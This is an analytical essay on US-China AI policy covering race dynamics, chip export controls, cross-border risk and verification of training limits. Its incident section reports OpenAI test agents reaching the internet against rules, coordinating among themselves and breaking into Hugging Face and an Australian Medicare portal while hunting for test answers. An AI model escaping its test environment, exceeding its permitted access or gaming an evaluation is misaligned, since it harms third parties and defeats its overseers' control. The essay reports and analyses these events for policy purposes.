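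Vance also said it feels like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies beg the government to regulate them. Established companies can benefit from rules that small competitors struggle to meet. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the rules would help China.

The claim that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead is plausible if the rules impose a long pause that only Americans observe. It is weak for tests, audits and incident reports, which take weeks of a company's time and don't stop it from working on its next model.

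### What China requires of its own companies

In the same CBS interview, Trump said that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He had earlier told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that "you can do anything in China", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

China has binding rules, and some apply before a product launches. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express in September that they depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch. After launch it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, regulators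 can also inspect the training data and algorithms. Caixin Global contrasts these compulsory filings and assessments with American federal policy, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

These rules leave out much of what worried the scientists at Sanders's meeting. China designed its early AI regulation largely for political control, and the duties apply only to companies that offer a service to the public, so a company that trains a dangerous model for its own use may escape them. Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service either, which is a serious gap because China's leading developers publish their weights.

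China addresses the more extreme dangers of AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law, and it gives outside evaluators no right to enter a laboratory.

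Chinese developers have a mixed record on safety. Concordia AI, a research group that reports on AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* reports that the group also found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with any release in the past year. The papers show growing interest among researchers, but researchers do not decide what companies release. The other five developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

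A Chinese chatbot faces more mandatory checks before launch than an American one does under federal law, so Trump is wrong that Chinese companies can do anything. It would be more accurate to say that China has no binding limit on how capable a model may become, though the United States has none either.

### Whether Beijing would slow down

On 14 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay's proposals a "Cold War playbook". Sacks took these responses as a refusal to slow down.

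Zhao reads the ministry's statement more narrowly, as a reply to the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous rather than a position on any particular way of slowing down. This reading fits the text better. In the same essay, Amodei had asked Washington to deny China chips, so Beijing was responding to proposals that together would have left it further behind.

Others with ties to the Chinese government sounded more open. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that month that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said Washington should show that its safety rules worked on its own companies before the two sides held substantive discussions. If Beijing is serious about this condition, American refusal to regulate makes Chinese restraint less likely.

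Xi has shown no sign of wanting a slowdown. Before the two leaders met on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Washington had not publicly offered Beijing a limit that would bind both countries equally. China's acceptance of such a limit is doubtful, but the evidence does not establish that it would refuse, especially if the limit were narrow and addressed dangers that both governments recognise.

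### A game with two outcomes

Two people can agree about China and still disagree about racing, as a simple game with illustrative numbers shows. Two countries each either restrain their AI developers or race. If both choose restraint, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

The example can also include a catastrophe that would take 10 points from each country, whoever caused it, and could happen only if at least one of them raced. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, each country loses 1 point on average, so a country that races alone gets 4 points instead of 5. The table shows a country's average result under a lower and a higher estimate of the danger.

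| Chance of catastrophe | The country's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with one racer, 15% with two | Restrain | 3 | −1 |
| | Race | 4 | −0.5 |
| 30% with one racer, 35% with two | Restrain | 3 | −3 |
| | Race | 2 | −2.5 |

At the lower estimate, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −0.5, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint from Beijing would not change Washington's best choice, because the United States would do better by racing even if China kept its promise. Only an agreement with penalties for racing would help.

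At the higher estimate, each country does best to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. The problem becomes one of assurance, in which each country needs enough confidence that the other will restrain. With these numbers, Washington should restrain if it thinks the chance that Beijing will do the same is better than one in three. If the danger were only slightly above the tipping point, say 22% with one racer and 27% with two, Washington would need to be about 71% confident that Beijing would restrain.

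The tipping point is a 20% chance of catastrophe when only one country races. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is at or below it, and Krueger's of more than 50% is far above. The comparison is loose, because neither was estimating the risk from a single racing country and because the tipping point depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 100 points instead of 10, the tipping point would fall to 2%. Trump, who calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, would put the danger near zero, and on that view racing makes sense. Part of the disagreement over racing China is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

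### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%.

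The model also includes enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe. At 0 the team doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has an advantage *d* and chooses a safety level *s*, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The enmity between the teams is *e*. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − *d*, so its average payoff from winning is roughly *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The trailing team therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader keeps its safety level at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d* is at least as large as *e*. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. If enmity rises to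 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

The most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. It averages about 67% if both know both teams' capabilities. A team that knows the race is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide it, while a team without that knowledge might be giving up safety for no gain.

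This is a reason for caution about publicising exactly how many months separate the two countries, but it doesn't follow that they should keep their safety work secret. In the model, teams choose once and cannot make agreements, and the harmful information is about capability. Information about precautions could have the opposite effect. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion argues in the Korea Times column that each government needs to know what the other fears and is doing about it, so that suspicion doesn't become "an excuse for reckless acceleration".

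### Amodei's two demands

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had previously thought even a substantial slowdown was unworkable because authoritarian countries would not slow down too. The faster pace of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

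He proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with their governments' help. The United States and its allies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express describes the essay's four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

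Amodei also agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argued that Chinese projects would run the risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily. He would therefore let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He wanted that lead to be "as large as possible" and urged Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

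The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed the essay within two days. Trump attacked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still wanted to keep the export controls while seeking coordination with China.

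The United States could slow its own AI development and still extend its lead if controls slowed China even more. Amodei accepts the race argument's premise about power but rejects its conclusion, because he thinks the United States can limit its companies without losing its lead. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, so he has an interest in that part of the plan. The plan works only if the controls hold China back more than they provoke it.

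### How chip controls are meant to buy time

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the best chips depend on American technology. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor Washington can control in whether China catches up. If export controls add six months to the American lead, American companies can spend up to six more months on safety without falling behind.

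Chinese companies got around the limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres, released on 16 November, is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

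The rule counts linked data centres together and covers access through intermediaries. It can apply to chips that a data centre already owns if the centre later rents them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must treat a data centre's refusal to name its customers as a warning sign. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

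It is too early to know how well the rule works. Brundage and Werner think earlier controls slowed China but also pushed its researchers to use chips more efficiently. The administration has been inconsistent, because Trump's willingness to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips conflicts with the belief that whoever wins AI wins everything. Beijing has discouraged its companies from relying on those chips because it wants its own chip industry.

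China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and many components for American data centres. After the November rule, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January unless they extend it.

Beijing calls these controls containment, and it has some reason to. American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead, and neither they nor Amodei has said how large a lead would be enough. The controls could give American companies time for safety work, but the November rule doesn't stop them from spending all of that time building stronger models. Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and now fear that it will use AI safety the same way.

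In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions when its advantage is larger and fewer when enmity is greater. Controls widen the leader's advantage, but they may also increase enmity. Suppose they raise the advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the race becomes more dangerous even though the leader is further ahead. Nobody can measure enmity between two governments this precisely, so the example shows only that a bigger lead need not make the world safer.

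A newer model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, includes a case in which the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, the trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, persuading Chinese leaders that the danger is real may do more for safety than another round of chip controls. But the controls would still give the United States some protection if persuasion failed.

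### Which policies the argument counts against

The race argument is strongest against a long pause or a deep cut in compute that only the United States accepts. American developers lead by about seven months, so a year's halt would probably let Chinese developers pass them, though Chinese progress would slow once there was nothing left to copy. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very high might still accept that loss.

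The argument from competition with China is much weaker against modest rules that the United States adopts alone. A month of testing, an outside audit or a duty to report incidents would leave most of the American lead in place. Stronger security against theft and distillation would probably extend it. The government could also stop a release in an emergency without stopping research, as it did in June.

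The objection to reciprocal limits has to be different, because in both versions of the game the two countries do better if both show restraint than if both race. The race is therefore a reason to want an agreement. The danger is that China would sign and then cheat, leaving the United States as the only country observing the limit. That danger depends on what American inspectors or instruments could detect, and on how quickly the United States could resume racing if it caught China cheating.

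Competition with China gives the United States almost no reason to refuse talks. Talking to Chinese officials doesn't slow an American training run, and Washington can keep its export controls while it talks. American officials could give away useful information about the country's capabilities, but they can choose what to discuss. An agreement would give Beijing some influence over the limits that both countries accepted, while Congress would keep control of every other American rule. Such an agreement could meet Trump's condition in the CBS interview, since a limit that slowed both countries equally would not put the United States in second place.

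## The argument that AI risks cross borders

Supporters of international cooperation start from where the harm would fall. An American laboratory's mistake could hurt people in Sydney or Shanghai, and a Chinese laboratory's mistake could hurt people in Ohio. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system built in one country can do grave harm in others.
2. The harmed country's law cannot prevent it.
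3. Coordinated precautions lower the risk more than national ones.
4. So countries should shape AI safety rules jointly.

Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. The textbook case is a factory that dumps waste in a river. The owner saves money and the town downstream pays to clean its water, so the owner has too little reason to stop. A government can tax or ban the dumping when the factory and the town are both in its country. But if the town is across a border, its government has no power over the factory, and the factory's government answers to voters who don't drink the polluted water.

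A company deciding how carefully to test a model is in a similar position, because it saves time by testing less but suffers only part of the harm from an accident. Its government can make it account for harm to people at home but has less reason to make it account for harm abroad. The comparison with the factory is imperfect because the worst AI accidents would also hurt the country where they began.

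### Which risks fit the argument

| Risk | Harm abroad | What the harmed country can do alone | What coordination adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Possibly worldwide | Very little | A great deal, since one careless developer is enough |
| Biological weapons | Worldwide if a disease spreads | Some preparation | A great deal, since an attacker can pick the least guarded model |
| Cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists | Common already | Strengthen its defences | A moderate amount |
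| Child safety and jobs | Some, through foreign products and trade | Most of what is needed | Little |

Loss of control fits every step of the argument but has the least evidence. A system that escaped its developer could run on rented servers in almost any country, and no single government could shut them all down. Nobody has seen this happen on a large scale. With biological weapons, the developer, the person who misuses the model and the first victims could be in three different countries. A government can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, but an epidemic that starts abroad will still reach its country.

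For cyberattacks, the argument is strongest when the attackers are criminals or terrorists, because the American and Chinese governments both employ hackers and neither is likely to give them up. Bessent said in a CNBC interview in May that the two governments would agree on a protocol to keep the strongest models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

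The argument that AI risks cross borders applies poorly to child safety and job loss. A Chinese chatbot could harm an American teenager, but Congress can fine the company or have the app removed. The main responses to job loss, such as taxes, retraining and employment law, are also national matters. Sobolik thought Americans should discuss these subjects without Chinese partners, and was right that they can.

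GCSP finds the same short list of extreme dangers in the rules of many countries, including the United States and China: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The texts largely support this. California's SB 53 covers all of these except manipulation. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control, and its 2025 version also covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. But the Chinese framework, unlike SB 53, is only guidance, so the overlap is in concerns rather than legal duties. Both countries also have binding rules to protect children from chatbots, and neither needed the other's help to write them.

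### The OpenAI incidents

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to. The best-documented break-ins were at Hugging Face and a health statistics portal run by the Australian government.

The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test of AI models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got online and searched for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. From 10 July they used other people's accounts, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of this improved their scores.

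Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had already gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it told Hugging Face and the public two days later. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to discover the problem. An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand how the agents were working together, and the tests resumed.

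The attack on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, mainly involved two American companies, but the Australian one crossed a border. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health institute and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

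Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to trace what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman did not mention the breach because he did not know about it.

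Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### What the law required

No law clearly required OpenAI to warn anyone. A California emergency services official told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around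 controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met some but not all of these conditions.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is stricter. It gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But lawyers disagree about whether European rules cover models still in testing. A report under the code would also have gone to the European Commission, which had no duty to pass it to the Australian government. The AI Act lets the Commission share such information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to set up this kind of exchange, which would not require them to adopt the same rules.

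Australian law left the decision to the company. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard as it went along, and that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. The police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, which was that nobody had formally reported a crime.

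Albanese called the hack minor, so it is weak evidence that AI will do grave harm across borders, but it is better evidence of the limits of national law. Australian officials could not see a test running on OpenAI's computers, and Kwon agreed that they might never have discovered the breach if the company had not written to them.

The harmed country's own law can still help somewhat. In November Albanese accepted a review's recommendations for mandatory incident reports and a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" and test models independently, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. His government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres that still need Australian approval. A parliamentary committee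 wants companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give the security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). But a startup in Hangzhou with no business in Australia could ignore these rules.

The United States could also have protected Australians without a treaty, by requiring OpenAI to secure its tests and report escapes promptly. OpenAI now wants a similar rule in California. It has asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

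An AI agent's accidental escape would be more dangerous between rival countries. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an agent inside the other's sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September is meant to help them after such an escape, but preventing one still depends on the developer's precautions.

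### How much one country can do alone

A calculation with invented figures shows how far national precautions go. Suppose one American and one Chinese developer each carry a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and precautions would cut this to 0.5%. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so an accident at one company makes an accident at the other no more or less likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that both companies avoid it:

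- If neither takes precautions, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 3.96%.
- If one does, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995, or 2.49%.
- If both do, it is 1 − 0.995 × 0.995, or about 1%.

American precautions alone remove about 1.5 percentage points of risk. They would remove almost exactly as much if the Chinese developer had already acted, so the United States has no reason to wait for China. But the other half of the possible reduction, also about 1.5 points, depends on the Chinese developer.

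Whether the two governments need an agreement depends on how much the precautions cost. Suppose the catastrophe would cost each country $1 trillion. Lowering the risk by 1.47 percentage points is worth $14.7 billion to the United States and the same to China. If American precautions cost $10 billion, the United States should take them whatever China does. If they cost $20 billion, the United States would lose money by acting alone, and so would China, so neither acts. But if both acted, each would spend $20 billion for a benefit of almost $30 billion. An agreement therefore matters most for expensive precautions, such as slowing development. Secure test environments and incident reports are cheap enough for a country to require by itself.

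Assuming that the risks are independent makes national action look more effective than it is. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, so better safeguards on American models may only send him to a Chinese one. In the extreme case, where the same plot would succeed with any unprotected model, the risk is 2% if neither or only one developer acts, and 0.5% if both do.

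Unequal risks have the opposite effect. American developers are ahead, so they will probably encounter new dangers first. If the American risk were 3% and the Chinese risk 1%, and precautions cut each by three quarters, the United States could achieve about 75% of the total risk reduction by acting alone. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed external systems, according to The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*. All three are American, like OpenAI, though Chinese companies may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

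### If the estimates are wrong

The 2% risk of catastrophe is an assumption. Krueger's estimate is far higher, and Trump calls the danger a hoax. Even if both risks were a tenth as large, about half of the possible reduction would still require action by the other side. But a smaller risk would justify less spending. The precautions that were worth $14.7 billion to the United States would be worth about $1.5 billion, and a costly slowdown would be much harder to justify.

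The assumed benefit of precautions is just as uncertain. If audits and tests miss the dangerous behaviour, two governments will gain little by agreeing on them.

For cyberattacks, the argument holds however likely AI is to cause human extinction. Agents have already broken into foreign systems by accident, and OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Even a government that dismisses superintelligence therefore has a reason to want other countries' developers to contain their agents.

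### Defences at home

A country that cannot control foreign AI developers can still strengthen its own defences. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. The advice suited Kwon's company, whose agent had broken in, but it was sound. In May, the Australian government had told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, and pointed them to basic measures such as patching software, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Good defences also work against attackers who would ignore international rules.

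Speed is the difficulty. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after OpenAI emailed a description of it, a warning that a hostile agent would not have given.

National defences are a weaker substitute for international agreement against the other dangers. A new disease can spread during the months it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine, and there is no tested defence against a powerful AI system that nobody controls. National defences are therefore a good reason not to wait for a treaty on hacking, but a poor reason to go without internationally agreed precautions against the gravest risks.

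### The weakest rule everyone will accept

If every government must consent to a rule, the one that wants the least regulation can hold out until the rule suits it. Agreement can also spread a mistake. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a reportable incident, so all three laws have the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

The same illustration shows when a weak common rule does damage. Suppose the United States would cut its developer's risk to 0.5% on its own, but the strictest rule Beijing will accept cuts each developer's risk only to 1.5%. If the common rule replaces the American one, the joint risk is 2.98%, higher than the 2.49% from acting alone. If the common rule is a minimum and the United States keeps its stricter law, the joint risk falls to 1.99%. The objection is therefore strong against a single uniform rule but weak against a minimum that countries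 may exceed, as they may with international aviation standards.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state legislators who wrote the American frontier AI laws asked the leading AI companies in September to negotiate a safety pact with independent checks. The legislators said the pact should not replace state, federal or international action.

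Even a minimum international standard could weaken American law in practice. Companies could tell Congress that they already meet it and that anything stricter would help China. Congress could refuse, but it has been reluctant to pass even a first frontier safety law. The lower figure of 1.99% also depends on the Chinese developer taking the precautions its government has promised.

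## Whether promises about AI can be verified

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thinks the United States could never know whether China was keeping such a promise. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. He contrasted AI with the U.S.-Soviet nuclear standoff, and his wording echoed Ronald Reagan's motto, "trust, but verify".

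Washington did not trust Moscow either, but it signed arms agreements because it could check them. A lack of trust is therefore a reason to want verification. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an AI pact on the same basis, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Sacks's argument thus depends on the second half of his sentence.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, used to be more confident that the location of AI chips could be verified. In 2025, playing down reports of chip smuggling, he said that AI server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and that it was "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be" (TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*). In May 2026, he thought the United States and China might agree on cybersecurity standards, according to Fox Business'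 *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

How easily one government can check another depends on what they promise. If they agree not to train models above a certain size, inspectors have to rule out a secret project anywhere in a large country. If they agree not to release a model until it passes a certain test, inspectors only have to examine the model that the developer hands over. If they agree to report serious incidents, inspectors depend on people admitting to incidents they might otherwise never hear about.

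*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of verification methods. It says inspectors have to confirm that a developer used its declared chips as it claimed and that it has no undeclared ones. The study outlines a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies, but concludes that cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

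### Finding the chips

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore argues that governments could keep a register that follows every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre. The register is so far only a proposal, and it would require inspections of China's own chip factories.

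Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. It has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

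Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One computer classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

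These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. A government could hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) favour tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, so the obstacle at known sites is political.

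### A training run in numbers

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the usual American threshold, would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips. This assumes each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum speed, so the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

The site would draw roughly 30 MW, three times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. An analyst could see the building and its cooling towers, the electricity supplier would record a heavy load day and night, and inspectors inside could count the chips. But none of this evidence would show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, so a large one is not suspicious in itself.

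Better algorithms will make the run easier to hide. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, the same model will soon need a much smaller site:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 96-day run | Approximate power |
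|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 30 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 3.3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |

Within about a year, the site would be almost too small for satellites to find reliably. Governments could lower the legal threshold, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

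A developer could also split the 30,000 chips among 30 sites of 1,000 each. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so long distances between them slow the run, but researchers are finding methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart expect that anyone breaking a ban on large runs would try highly distributed training.

The shift of computing power towards running models creates a different problem. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and a limit on training does not count the extra computation. Training also increasingly includes long periods in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. During those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

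### What the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe how security features in chips could record each chip's work for inspectors to analyse confidentially. Many chips already have features that check their software at startup or protect the data they process, but nobody has built a version that rival governments would trust. Washington would suspect that records from Chinese-made chips were false, while Beijing would suspect the United States of using American chips to spy. Many older chips might also need replacing.

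Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips, and a small computer trusted by both sides could check it against the declared work. The trusted computer could also rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether it gets the same result. Both ideas are still proposals with unsolved technical problems.

Sensors that measure electricity are further along in development. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, which included no training. It still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between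 periods of ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

The prototype gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking for alarms from many chips at once, as would happen in a large training run, but nobody has tested this at scale.

The detector also needs an honest recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the developer's own chips. Kimpson found that a developer could spoil the recording by secretly training during it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level completely hid one type of disguised training, and the detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training, so they could miss unfamiliar kinds of disguise. Kimpson cites one that identified training with 98% accuracy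 but caught only 43% of cases when the training was disguised in a way not included in its examples.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper and less intrusive. In each step of a large training run, the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It identified at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs.

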